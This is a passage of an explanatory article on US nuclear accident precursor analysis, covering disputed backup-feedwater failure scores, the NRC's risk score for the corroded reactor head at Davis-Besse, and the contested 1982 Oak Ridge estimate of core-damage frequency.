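| Point Beach 1, 1974 | Clogged strainers | 1.0 |
| Turkey Point 3, 1974 | Overtightened packing and a faulty controller | 1.0 |
| Kewaunee, 1975 | Clogged strainers | 1.0 |
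| Davis-Besse 1, 1977 | Mechanical binding and blown control fuses | 1.0 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Failed instrumentation | 1.0 |
| Farley 1, 1978 | A pump that did not start, and open bypass valves | 0.5 |
| Three Mile Island 2, 1979 | Closed valves | 0.5 |

The weights add up to 6.1 failures. At a rate of 1.1 in 1,000, that implies about 5,500 demands on the system, most of them tests. With only eight events, the 95 percent confidence interval from chance variation alone is about 0.5 to 2.2 in 1,000. INPO's estimate is well below that range, so the small sample cannot explain the whole disagreement.

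The rest comes from deciding what counts as a failure. INPO argued that in many cases the system had not completely lost its function, or that staff had found the fault while testing equipment after maintenance. At Davis-Besse in 1977, for example, the pumps had started but their speed control had failed. INPO's rate would mean only about one failure over the same 5,500 demands.

The Oak Ridge figure may also have been too low, because it left out periods when the system was out for maintenance and pumps that started but later stopped. Basin and colleagues add that the calculation used the operating years of all reactors, although only pressurized water reactors have this system. A single rate also could not describe every plant. An NRC study had estimated that the system's reliability varied between plants by as much as a factor of 100, and more than half of the events that Oak Ridge used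 came from plants that the study had rated as having fairly reliable systems.

Several of the eight events were common-cause failures, in which a shared problem such as clogged strainers, overtightened packing or closed valves can stop every pump in the system. Shared causes also make it harder to score an event in which only one part of a system failed. Suppose a plant has two diesel generators, each fails 2 times in 100, and one failure in ten has a cause that disables both. If one diesel fails, the chance that the other fails too is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 12 in 100. An analyst who is sure that the first failure had an isolated cause would use 2 in 100 instead. This choice can change the CCDP by a factor of six. Because the rule is to treat successes as luck, the higher figure can apply even if the second diesel started normally.

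The 1982 study gave no uncertainty range for its individual scores. Basin and colleagues concluded that the scores were good enough for ranking events but should not be taken as accurate probabilities. The ranking was less stable than that conclusion suggests. In March 1978 the Rancho Seco plant in California lost much of its instrumentation, and its steam generators boiled dry. Oak Ridge scored the event at 0.25 and ranked it third, while INPO scored it below 0.00036, about 700 times lower, and ranked it sixteenth.

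In 1983 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety expected large differences to remain even if both groups used the same detailed event trees, according to Minogue's summary of its comments. The committee called the treatment of human error "highly subjective" and suggested that analysts calculate the risk in several ways and explain why the results differed. The NRC now asks its analysts to identify the main uncertainties in each detailed analysis and, where possible, to test how much the score changes under other assumptions.

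## Scoring a hidden fault such as the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

A safety system can be broken for months without an initiating event, such as a storm or a fire, occurring. In that case, analysts estimate how likely such an event was while the fault lasted and how likely it was to lead to core damage. They then subtract the plant's normal risk over the same period to get the ΔCDP.

### Exposure time

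The length of that period is called the exposure time. The invented plant from earlier loses outside power once in ten years. If its diesel generators fail, it depends on a steam-driven pump that itself fails 1 time in 100. Suppose that the diesels cannot start and nobody notices. The ΔCDP grows in proportion to the exposure time:

| Exposure time | Probability of core damage with the diesels broken | Normal probability | ΔCDP |
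|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.0019 × 0.01 = 0.000019 | 0.0000002 | 0.000019 |
| Three months | 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.00025 | 0.0000025 | 0.00025 |
| One year | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00099 |

If the plant had lost outside power while the diesels were broken, the event would have scored 1 in 100, however briefly they had been broken. A week with broken diesels but no loss of outside power scores about 500 times less.

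NRC analysts usually count no more than one year of exposure, even if the fault is much older. This makes the score easy to compare with a yearly accident frequency, but a fault that lasted twenty years gets the same score as an identical one that lasted one year. The limit matters less for damage that grows, because the last year is normally the most dangerous.

### The cavity in the reactor head

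The reactor head at Davis-Besse, a pressurized water reactor in Ohio, was a steel cap 18 feet (5.5 metres) across and about 6 inches (15 centimetres) thick, bolted to the top of the reactor vessel. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it, carrying the mechanisms that move the control rods. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps to control the chain reaction but can corrode the head's low-alloy steel if it stays wet. A stainless steel lining, or cladding, about 5 millimetres thick protected the inside of the head from corrosion but was not designed to hold back the pressure.

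FirstEnergy, the operator, shut the reactor down on February 16, 2002, to refuel it and inspect the nozzles. Staff cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three nozzles with leaking cracks. In March, one of these nozzles came loose during repairs, and staff found a pineapple-sized cavity beside it. Across an area of about 16.5 square inches (106 square centimetres), only the cladding was left to hold in water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The cladding had bulged and showed signs of cracking. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office, called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

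If the cladding had burst, the plant would have had a loss-of-coolant accident. The emergency pumps would first have drawn water from a large tank. Once the tank ran low, they would have had to recirculate the water spilled inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. That water collects in a pit called the sump and passes through a screen on its way back to the pumps.

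FirstEnergy found two faults in this arrangement while the plant was shut. On September 4, 2002, it concluded that unsuitable paint and other debris could have blocked the screen. Both trains of emergency cooling drew on the same sump, so a blockage would have been a common-cause failure. On October 22 it reported that debris could also have destroyed the high-pressure injection pumps, each of which lubricated one of its bearings with the water it pumped. Later tests showed that even a small amount of fibre in the water would have made these pumps fail fairly quickly.

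The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) treated the corroded head, the sump and the pumps as one degraded condition lasting a year, from February 2001 to February 2002. All three faults had existed for at least that long, and the pump flaw dated from the plant's original design. The ΔCDP was 6 in 1,000.

### The chance of a burst

The corrosion made every size of break far more likely than in the NRC's standard model of the plant:

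| Size of break | Normal chance per year | Chance in the year before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.000005 | 0.03 |
| Medium | 0.00004 | 0.015 |
| Small | 0.0005 | 0.17 |

No plant had ever had a burst like this, so analysts could not take these figures from failure records. Most of them came from a simulation at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which worked roughly as follows:

1. Experts estimated how large the cavity had been a year before its discovery and how long ago the damage had begun. They gave a range of possible values, with a probability for each.
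2. The simulation combined these with a range of growth rates for the cracks and the cavity, and calculated many possible states of the head in February 2002.
3. For each state, it compared the damage with the strength of the metal to determine whether the head would have failed by then.
4. If the head had failed, it classed the break as small, medium or large.

The head survived in about 80 percent of the simulated histories. It had a small break in 16.9 percent, a medium one in 0.5 percent and a large one in 2.6 percent. For medium breaks, the NRC added a separate 1 percent chance that a cracked nozzle would snap and shoot out of the head, for the total of 0.015 in the table.

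The simulation treated the size of the cavity in February 2002 as uncertain, even though staff had since measured it. This choice had a very large effect on the result. Oak Ridge estimated that the cavity as found would have burst at between 2,700 and 3,300 pounds per square inch, compared with a normal operating pressure of about 2,185. From this, the NRC calculated about a 2 in 10,000 chance that a pressure rise would burst the cavity within a year, roughly a thousandth of the simulation's 20 percent.

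Leaving the cavity's size open follows the analysts' usual rule of treating successes as chance. The corrosion could have gone faster, and nobody at the plant was watching it. But the range of possible cavities rested largely on expert judgement, whereas analysts can base a diesel generator's failure rate on many past starts. The strength of the cavity as found was also uncertain. The GAO's consultants reported that Oak Ridge had machined cavities into a spare reactor head and tested them until they burst. One burst at 2,700 pounds per square inch and another at 2,000, which is below Davis-Besse's operating pressure.

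### From a burst to core damage

Analysts next needed the probability that debris would block the sump. The NRC's plant models had long used 5 in 100,000 for every kind of accident, and WASH-1400 had used 1 in a million. A 2002 study for the NRC suggested that such figures were much too low. It compared the debris likely to reach each plant's screen with the amount needed to block it, and converted verbal judgements into probabilities, such as 0.6 for "likely" and 0.4 for "possible".

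The NRC's analysts adapted these numbers to a break in the head, which had almost no fibrous insulation nearby. For a large break, they thought anything from 0.1 to 0.4 was reasonable and used the geometric mean, 0.2. Lewis and colleagues had harshly criticized the use of a geometric mean in WASH-1400, where the two figures differed by a factor of a million. Here the arithmetic mean would have been 0.25, which would not have changed the result much.

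The pumps may still draw enough water through a blocked screen to cool the core. The analysts estimated a 0.8 chance that they would fail to do so after a large break. They gave the crew no credit for improvising because the plant had no procedure for a blocked sump and no way to flush the screen backwards.

The most important path to core damage is therefore a large break, a blocked screen and pumps that cannot cope: 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048. The NRC's own figure for large breaks is 0.0044. The difference comes mainly from rounding, because the chance of a large break was closer to 0.026 than to 0.03. Using 0.026 gives 0.00416, and a 1 in 100 chance that the crew would fail to switch the pumps to the sump adds 0.00026. Similar multiplications reproduce most of the rest of the score:

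| Path to core damage | Main multiplication | NRC figure |
|---|---|---|
| Large break; recirculation fails | 0.026 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.01) | 0.0044 |
| Medium break; crew does not cool the reactor quickly; high-pressure pumps fail | 0.015 × 0.06 × 1 | 0.00091 |
| Medium break; screen blocks and pumps cannot cope | 0.015 × 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.00027 |
| Small break; crew does not cool the reactor; high-pressure pumps fail | 0.17 × 0.001 × 1 | 0.00018 |
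| All other paths | | 0.0004 |
| Total | | 0.0062 |

The third row of the NRC's figures includes smaller contributions that the multiplication leaves out. Analysts entered a 1 in the rows for the high-pressure pumps because they assumed these pumps would certainly fail once they had to recirculate water from the sump. Subtracting the plant's normal one-year probability of core damage, 0.000063, leaves 0.0061, which the NRC rounded to 6 in 1,000.

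Small breaks were by far the most likely but contributed little to the score, because they would have carried less debris to the sump and left the crew more ways to cool the core. Large breaks made up about an eighth of the simulated bursts but contributed about 70 percent of the score.

### Three faults at once

The NRC also ran the model with only some of the faults present:

| Faults in the model | ΔCDP |
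|---|---|
| Corroded head only | 6 in 10,000 |
| Debris around the sump only | 1 in a million |
| Faulty high-pressure pumps only | 3 in a million |
| Head and pumps | 2 in 1,000 |
| Head and sump | 5 in 1,000 |
| Head, sump and pumps | 6 in 1,000 |

The first three scores add up to about 6 in 10,000, a tenth of the score for all the faults together. Risks multiply in this way when one fault makes an initiating event more likely and another weakens the response to it. Suppose a plant has a break once in 1,000 years and its safeguard fails 1 time in 1,000. Core damage then has a frequency of 1 in a million per year. A fault that makes breaks a hundred times more likely raises this to 1 in 10,000 per year, and so does a fault that makes the safeguard a hundred times more likely to fail. Together, the two faults raise it to 1 in 100 per year.

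Some of the tenfold difference at Davis-Besse came from a change in assumptions about sumps in general. When analysts scored the corroded head alone, they used the old figure of 5 in 100,000 for the chance of a blocked sump. When they included the faulty pumps and used the newer study's assumptions for a sump without the extra debris, the ΔCDP was between 2 and 4 in 1,000. The debris specific to Davis-Besse therefore added less than it appears to from the table. A plant with ordinary amounts of debris could also have been in serious trouble if its reactor head had burst.

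NRC inspectors had rated each fault separately, marking the head Red, the sump Yellow and the pumps White. Adding up or comparing those ratings would not have shown the combined risk. The corroded head alone, with the old sump figure, would not have reached the 1 in 1,000 needed for a significant precursor.

### How far the score could move

The NRC gave no uncertainty distribution for the 6 in 1,000, because its methods for estimating breaks and sump failures did not produce one. Analysts changed the assumptions in groups instead:

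| What analysts changed | Range of ΔCDP |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about how the head would crack and burst | About 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100 |
| Chance of sump failure, from the old figure to certain failure | 2 in 1,000 to 4 in 100 |
| Reliability of the high-pressure pumps | 5 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000 |

The NRC considered it unrealistic to assume that the sump was certain to fail. With the highest probabilities it thought credible, the score was about 1 in 100. All of these combined cases were above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the classification is much more certain than the exact score.

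The score depended more on the size of the simulated breaks than on how often the head burst. Across nine versions of the simulation, the chance of a break stayed between about 14 and 25 percent. In one version, almost no large breaks occurred, but medium breaks became so much more common that the score still rose slightly, to 7 in 1,000. In another, large and medium breaks were both common, and the score reached 28 in 1,000.

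These ranges leave out some sources of uncertainty. The NRC acknowledged that other experts, or different questions to the same experts, might have produced different results. The NRC also did not account for the possibility that staff would have found the cavity on a different date. FirstEnergy inspected the nozzles in February 2002 only because another plant had found dangerous cracks the year before, and a later discovery would have given the cavity more time to grow.

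### The postponed inspection

In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can weaken a nozzle until the pressure ejects it, causing a medium-sized loss-of-coolant accident. In August the NRC asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdown, planned for March 31, 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down but then accepted a compromise date of February 16.

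The GAO reconstructed how NRC staff had estimated the risk of waiting. The staff put the frequency of a nozzle ejection at 0.02 per year and multiplied it by 0.0027, FirstEnergy's figure for the chance that an ejection would end in core damage. The product is 5.4 in 100,000 per year, or 7 in a million over the seven extra weeks (0.13 of a year). The staff rounded this to 5 in a million.

Three university engineers reviewed the estimate for the GAO. They objected mainly that it covered only nozzle ejection and left out corrosion of the head. They also found no analysis of uncertainty, although the ejection frequency was little better than a guess. FirstEnergy had calculated about 0.0026 per year. NRC staff got 0.034 after giving the company no credit for an earlier inspection, then lowered this to 0.02 as a "best estimate". The reviewers interviewed about a dozen people involved in the decision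 and got different accounts of where the figure had come from.

The GAO also argued that the estimate was too high by the NRC's own standards. The guidance the staff had used would not normally allow a change that raised the core damage frequency by more than 1 in 100,000 per year, and the estimate was 5.4 in 100,000. The NRC replied that this figure was only an intermediate step. Because the plant would run for only seven more weeks, the NRC said, the increase averaged over a year was about 5 in a million, which was acceptable. The GAO's consultants compared this reasoning to that of a driver who goes 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage for the rest, and claims an average speed of 10 miles per hour.

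The NRC was right that a shorter exposure means a lower total risk, and ΔCDP also falls as exposure gets shorter. But the guidance set a limit on the yearly frequency, and averaging could bring almost any danger under that limit if the danger was brief enough. The GAO found no sign that the agency had used this averaging before February 2004, more than two years after the decision.

On corrosion, the NRC answered that any risk assessment depends on complete and accurate information from the operator. Its staff had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head. At other plants of the same make, leaking nozzles had shown only small deposits of dry boric acid and no corrosion. The GAO responded that the NRC had known about boric acid clogging equipment at Davis-Besse and about rust particles in the air. The NRC had also known since 1987 of tests in which boric acid corroded carbon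 steel at nearly 5 inches a year.

The 2001 calculation was fairly accurate for the one danger it covered, nozzle ejection. When the NRC recalculated that risk alone in 2005, it got 5 in 100,000 for a year and 6 in a million for six weeks. The close match is partly luck, since the agency had by then halved the ejection frequency. The cavity, which nobody had included, was more than ten times as dangerous, even without the faults in the sump and pumps. Some members of the Lewis committee had worried about this kind of gap in 1978.

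The GAO objected to how the NRC had reached its decision, but did not necessarily think the decision was wrong, given how little the agency knew at the time. The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down, kept no record of key meetings and took a year to give its reasons in writing. The agency maintained that its existing guidance was sufficient in the vast majority of situations. It also pointed out that an inspection on December 31 would have found the same corrosion.

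### The dispute over how fast the cavity grew

FirstEnergy's investigation had concluded that the nozzle beside the cavity had probably leaked for six to eight years, and that the cavity had grown by about 2 inches a year over the last four. In December 2006 Exponent, an engineering consultancy the company had hired, reported instead that most of the cavity had formed between October or November 2001 and February 2002. Powers (2007), in *Davis-Besse; Exponent Report Sections 2 and 10*, forwarded Exponent's main conclusions to the NRC.

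They relied partly on new laboratory tests of metal from the damaged nozzle, in which cracks grew three to four times as fast as FirstEnergy had assumed. They also modelled the escaping water. In their reconstruction, the cavity grew downwards until it uncovered a second crack, in the weld around the nozzle. The leak then increased eightfold, to about 0.16 gallons (0.6 litres) a minute, and a fast jet of water helped cut away the steel. Plant records showed a rise in unexplained leakage that roughly matched the reconstruction in size and timing.

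FirstEnergy had a financial reason to prefer this version. It had commissioned the work for an insurance claim, and its policy covered sudden, unforeseeable events but not ordinary wear and tear. The NRC's *Demand for Information* (2007) required the company to explain itself. In *Response to Demand for Information*, Hagan (2007) replied for FirstEnergy that the company stood by its original investigation. He wrote that staff would have detected the leak before the refuelling shutdown in spring 2000 if they had carried out the plant's corrosion programme properly.

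Hagan also repeated an admission by FirstEnergy that bears on the 2001 risk estimate. FirstEnergy accepted that the Department of Justice could prove that the company's employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC between September 3 and November 28, 2001, while the agency was deciding whether the inspection could wait.

The insurance claim is a good reason to be cautious about the consultants' timeline, but not to dismiss it. The crack tests came from work for the NRC at Argonne National Laboratory. According to Powers's extract, the agency's own staff had suggested in December 2002 that the cavity might have grown at 7 inches a year towards the end.

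Faster cavity growth would have opposing effects on the score. It would lower the risk because the head would have been fairly sound for most of the year that the analysts modelled. But if the steel was disappearing within weeks, a slightly earlier start could have burst the cladding before the shutdown. Faster growth also makes the postponement look worse, because the seven extra weeks would fall in the period when most of the cavity formed, and an inspection on December 31 might have found a smaller hole.

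### Years without a precursor

A list of precursors drawn up in 2001 would have included none of these faults, although all of them already existed. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the unexplained leakage that the plant's operating rules allowed. Boric acid repeatedly clogged the filters of radiation monitors and coated the air coolers, but these warning signs fell outside precursor screening because the plant had no initiating event and nobody knew that a safety system had failed.

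People saw some of the evidence without recognising it. According to the GAO, a FirstEnergy official said that during the 2000 refuelling shutdown staff had given an NRC inspector photographs showing streaks of rust on the head. The inspector did not specifically remember them. The NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer for years, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

The precursor program then took almost three years to publish a final score, partly because Oak Ridge did not finish analyzing the head until June 2004. The program published the score on January 31, 2005, ten months after the NRC had allowed the plant to restart. By then FirstEnergy had replaced the damaged head. The flaw in the high-pressure pumps had gone uncounted the longest, about 25 years, because those pumps had never had to recirculate water full of debris.

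## The 1982 accident frequency estimate and the dispute over it

To estimate an accident frequency, analysts add up the events' CCDPs and divide by the number of reactor-years over which the events occurred. Suppose that a group of reactors runs for 100 reactor-years and loses outside power eleven times. Ten of these losses have a CCDP of 1 in 10,000 each. During the eleventh, the diesel generators also fail, and the CCDP is 1 in 100. The CCDPs add up to 0.011, with the eleventh event contributing ten times as much as the other ten combined. Dividing by 100 reactor-years gives an estimated frequency of 0.11 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

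George Apostolakis and Ali Mosleh had described a similar approach in 1979. It treats a near miss as a fraction of an accident, so analysts can estimate how often accidents happen even when there have been few or none.

### The parts of the total

The 1982 study covered 432 reactor-years, from 1969 to 1979. Minarick and Kukielka put the frequency of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years (1.7 to 4.5 × 10⁻³). The upper figure is the plain sum of the scores divided by 432. Minogue lists most of its parts:

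| Contribution | Sum of scores | Per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Other significant precursors with an initiating event | About 0.17 | 0.4 |
| Losses of main feedwater | About 0.13 | 0.3 |
| Total | About 1.9 | 4.5 |

The feedwater figure is the published total minus the other rows. Operators did not have to report losses of feedwater, so the team could not score them one by one. Instead, it multiplied an estimate of how often plants lost feedwater by the chance that the backup systems would then fail. The estimate came from an NRC study that counted eighty such losses in three years, about half of which the crew could have reversed quickly.

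The sum excludes many highly ranked precursors because they involved no initiating event. In May 1974, for example, none of the three backup feedwater pumps at Turkey Point Unit 3 in Florida started during a test. The team scored this failure at 0.025, one of the highest scores in the study. Adding that score to the total would have counted a feedwater loss that never happened. The failed test still affected the estimate indirectly by raising the failure rate the team used for backup feedwater at every plant.

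Three Mile Island makes up about half of the total, and the three largest events make up about 84 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether those events were typical of the period and could happen again. In July 1982 the NRC sent a summary of the study to the appeal board hearing the Rancho Seco licensing case. In *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, Novak told the board that the study was a contractor's assessment and not an NRC position. He added that changes the agency had required since those accidents and similar ones should mitigate about 85 percent of the risk.

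### The light bulb at Rancho Seco

On March 20, 1978, an operator at Rancho Seco, a pressurized water reactor near Sacramento, dropped a small light bulb while replacing it in a control panel. The bulb caused a short circuit that cut power to much of the plant's "non-nuclear instrumentation", which measures temperatures, pressures, flows and water levels. The automatic controls relied on signals from these instruments, so the plant lost its main feedwater, the backup system did not deliver water when it should have, and the steam generators boiled dry.

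When feedwater did reach the steam generators, it cooled the reactor too quickly while the pressure was still high. Steel becomes more brittle as it cools, and high pressure could crack a suddenly chilled reactor vessel. Engineers call this danger pressurized thermal shock. WASH-1400 had dismissed a ruptured vessel as too unlikely to matter. Minogue conceded that the Rancho Seco event was arguably a new class of accident that risk assessments had not covered.

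Oak Ridge classified the event as a loss of feedwater, the sequence in which the core overheats, and gave it a score of 0.25. That score adds 0.6 per 1,000 reactor-years to the estimate, about twelve times the total frequency in WASH-1400. INPO's score of less than 0.00036 would reduce the contribution to almost nothing.

The NRC responded by requiring better power supplies for such instruments. Even so, Crystal River Unit 3 in Florida lost power to the same kind of instruments in February 1980, less than two years after Rancho Seco. Oak Ridge scored that event at about 4 in 1,000.

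### A lower end below the observed rate

One accident in 432 reactor-years is a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. The upper end of the published range is about twice that, because the near misses add almost as much as the accident itself. The lower end, 1.7 per 1,000, is harder to explain because it is below the observed accident rate.

Minarick's team published a range because it suspected that the plain sum was too high. The method assigns some probability of failure to equipment that worked, which can count part of the risk twice. According to ACRS, early calculations suggested that this could inflate the result by as much as a factor of three. The lower end of the range is the sum divided by about 2.6.

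Three Mile Island alone contributes 2.3 to the estimate, so correcting only the near misses could not have brought the figure below that. Dividing everything except Three Mile Island by 2.6 would have given a total of about 3.1. The published lower end also reduces the weight given to Three Mile Island, in effect counting it as 0.38 of an accident.

A weight below 1 for Three Mile Island can be reasonable, since a single accident could have happened early by bad luck and is weak evidence about the underlying rate. In February 1983 an NRC official, A. Rusiik, told the advisory committee's reliability subcommittee that a weight of 1 biased the estimate. Rusiik wanted the team to calculate a probability for the accident, as it had for the other events. But the lower end of the estimate was only a rough allowance for overcounting, and no one had calculated that 0.38 was the right weight.

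The range also left out the uncertainty due to chance. One accident in 432 reactor-years gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.06 to 13 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre, reasoned similarly in the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report, writing that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. He also asked whether anyone could say that, in early 1979, such an accident was to be expected every four years or every hundred.

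### Where the studies agreed

The published range is 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 figure of 0.05 per 1,000 reactor-years. Part of that gap exists because WASH-1400 counted only core melts, whereas Oak Ridge also counted less severe core damage. Duke Power, which ran the Oconee reactors in South Carolina, told the NRC that the two measures differed by about a factor of ten. That objection is weaker for Three Mile Island, the largest contributor to the estimate, because about half of its core melted.

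The difference in the totals is surprising because the two studies mostly agreed on the rates that go into such a calculation. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of their rates for initiating events and system failures were within a factor of ten of those in WASH-1400:

| Rate | Oak Ridge | WASH-1400 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power, per year | 0.041 | 0.04 |
| Small loss-of-coolant accident in a pressurized water reactor, per year | 0.0083 | 0.001 |
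| Failure of both main high-pressure injection systems in a boiling water reactor, per demand | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |
| Failure to lower the pressure in a boiling water reactor, per demand | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Failure of backup feedwater in a pressurized water reactor, per demand | 0.0011 | 0.000037 |

Minarick told the advisory committee that the last two, along with long-term cooling in pressurized water reactors, were the exceptions to the general agreement. The tenfold margin is also generous, because if an accident needs two failures and each is five times as likely as WASH-1400 assumed, the accident is twenty-five times as likely.

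Minogue's figures help estimate how much of the gap came from the rates. His office put the Oak Ridge rates into an ordinary event-tree calculation, without using the combinations of failures that had actually occurred, and got 0.67 per 1,000 reactor-years for pressurized water reactors. WASH-1400 had about 0.06 for that type, so the different rates account for roughly a factor of eleven. The remaining step from 0.67 to 4.5 is a factor of about seven. This division is rough because the 4.5 also covers boiling water reactors, but it suggests that both the rates and the actual combinations mattered.

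An ordinary event-tree calculation can easily miss combinations of failures like those caused by the Browns Ferry fire and the short circuit at Rancho Seco. Minogue attributed the significant differences in predictions to common-cause failures and other subtle interactions that PRAs could not yet model, and to the general uncertainty of PRA.

Chance could also explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it. If WASH-1400's figure had been right, the probability of an accident within 432 reactor-years would have been only 2 percent.

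### INPO's factor of thirty

INPO assembled a review team from its own staff, the utilities, private consultants and the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body. In September 1982 the team reported that Oak Ridge had overestimated the frequency by a factor of thirty. Dividing Oak Ridge's estimate of 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years by thirty gives 0.15 per 1,000, or one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years.

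INPO's estimate depended on several changes to the assumptions. INPO gave plant staff much more credit for making repairs. Where Oak Ridge had assumed a failure was beyond quick repair and given it a weight of 1, INPO used weights of 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01. It also included equipment that the standard event trees left out, and used lower failure rates for backup feedwater and for the system that lowers the pressure in a boiling water reactor.

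INPO took account of improvements that plants had made since the events. Staff had removed the fine strainers that clogged backup feedwater pumps at Point Beach and Kewaunee, and Rancho Seco had more reliable instruments. La Crosse had added another diesel generator and petrol-driven water pumps. These improvements are good reasons to expect fewer accidents in future, but they do not affect Oak Ridge's estimate of how dangerous the plants had been in the 1970s.

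INPO's most questionable change was to argue for using about 1,500 reactor-years of commercial operation across the non-communist world, up to 1982, instead of 432. A longer record would have been welcome, since 432 reactor-years is short, but INPO did not look for precursors in the added years. Counting the extra operating time without any precursors that occurred in it makes accidents look rarer.

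Minogue doubted that the factor of thirty applied to the overall frequency. INPO had apparently left out Three Mile Island, added up its own scores for the remaining significant precursors, and compared the result with the same sum from Oak Ridge. That sum included faults with no initiating event, which do not belong in a frequency, and took no proper account of feedwater losses. The NRC's research office recalculated the total from INPO's assumptions:

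| Contribution | With INPO's assumptions, per 1,000 reactor-years | Reduction from Oak Ridge's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| Browns Ferry | 0.008 | 0.9 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.0008 | 0.6 |
| Other significant precursors with an initiating event | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Losses of main feedwater | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.76 | 3.7 |

INPO's total is about a sixth of the Oak Ridge figure. Nearly half of the reduction comes from the longer record, which lowered the weight of Three Mile Island from 1 to 0.27. Most of the rest comes from much lower scores for Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. Oak Ridge and INPO also differ by a factor of four to seven in two other comparisons, one without the three largest events and one with ordinary event trees. In the event-tree comparison, the gap might widen to a factor of ten with full credit for another source of water that INPO thought crews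 could have used. Oak Ridge doubted that crews before 1979 would have used it so reliably.

Even with INPO's assumptions, the estimate was about fifteen times the WASH-1400 figure. Unless Three Mile Island could be excluded, the dispute between INPO and Oak Ridge was therefore mostly about how far WASH-1400 had underestimated the risk. Without the three largest events, INPO's assumptions gave about 0.12 per 1,000, still more than twice the WASH-1400 figure.

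### Accepting the ranking but not the number

The reviewers from Minarick's own company, Basin and colleagues, accepted the scores for ranking events but did not trust the frequency as an absolute number. They called it a "semi-quantitative indicator" of the industry's past performance and argued analysts could use it to follow trends if they calculated it the same way each time.

A chart on the first page of results in the 1982 report compared the estimate with those of WASH-1400 and a German risk study, and with the rate implied by Three Mile Island alone. Basin and colleagues thought the chart was misleading and blamed it for much of the controversy. They argued that a PRA describes one plant in detail, whereas the Oak Ridge figure was an average based on simple models of many plants. This is a good reason not to read the figure as the risk of any particular reactor, but a less convincing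 reason to avoid all comparison, because WASH-1400 had also applied its results from two reactors to a hundred.

The NRC office that analysed operating data made a related objection. If a few plants were far more dangerous than the rest, it said, they would dominate the average, which would then describe the worst plants better than the typical one. Some of the study's data were consistent with this. Three Mile Island Unit 2 and Rancho Seco both had Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and plants with reactors from that manufacturer had ten of the 47 significant precursors in the team's trend analysis, when about five would have been expected from their share of operating time. But a statistical test across the four manufacturers found no clear difference. An average that depends on a few bad plants can still be the right figure for estimating how often an accident will happen somewhere in the country.

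Other reviewers focused on the estimate's lack of an uncertainty range. A team at the University of Maryland found no systematic errors in the arithmetic but doubted that comparing the estimate with PRAs meant much without an uncertainty range. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's reviewers thought that the estimate should be comparable with PRA results "in some average sense", once somebody had analysed the uncertainty.

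The NRC's commissioners discussed the study at a briefing in July 1982, just after its release. Robert Bernero, who headed the agency's risk analysis division, said it had come out with "a little bit of excitement". In the transcript, the commissioners mostly ask how the team reached its numbers. Commissioner Ahearne pointed out that the repair credits assumed staff would usually do the right thing, and Minarick agreed. Chairman Palladino asked whether anyone could confirm the estimate of about 5,600 demands on backup feedwater. Minarick said this would require reviewing every plant's records, but he was certain the figure was right to within a factor of ten. Bernero said small loss-of-coolant accidents had turned out to be about ten times as common as WASH-1400 had assumed, and that newer risk assessments already used a higher rate.

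The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards generally supported the program in a May 1983 letter. It regarded the frequency as an estimate for 1969 to 1979, not a forecast. On the possible threefold overcount, it said that none of the alternative methods was clearly right. The committee asked the NRC to publish an explanation of why Oak Ridge and INPO had scored the same 52 events so differently. It also wanted future studies to stop automatically discarding single failures, since frequent ones could indicate bad maintenance.

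### The research office's position in 1983

By October 1983, the contractors had revised their estimate to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years in response to the reviews. Minogue compared this with an average of about 0.3 from the PRAs published by then. The revised estimate was still four to twelve times higher. The average from these newer PRAs was itself six times the WASH-1400 figure.

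Minogue argued that the two sets of results were "not inconsistent" if one allowed for the uncertainty and left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. Removing those three events from the original estimate leaves about 0.7 per 1,000, just over twice the PRA average. His office assumed that the NRC's changes had been effective and would make similar events much less likely.

The assumption was reasonable for those particular faults, but it does not justify leaving the events out of an estimate for the 1970s. It is also a risky basis for predicting future accidents. Before each of the three events, few people would have named its exact cause as the next serious danger, and fixing those causes does not show that there were no others like them. An analyst who removes every bad event once its cause is fixed will always get a reassuring result.

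Minogue ranked the frequency estimate last among the program's uses, behind finding gaps in PRAs. Basin and colleagues gave an example of such a gap. In May 1979 the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey lost its feedwater, and operators shut valves in all the loops that circulate water through the reactor. The team scored the event at 0.016, but an unpublished PRA of the plant did not include that sequence.

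### The estimate for 1980 and 1981

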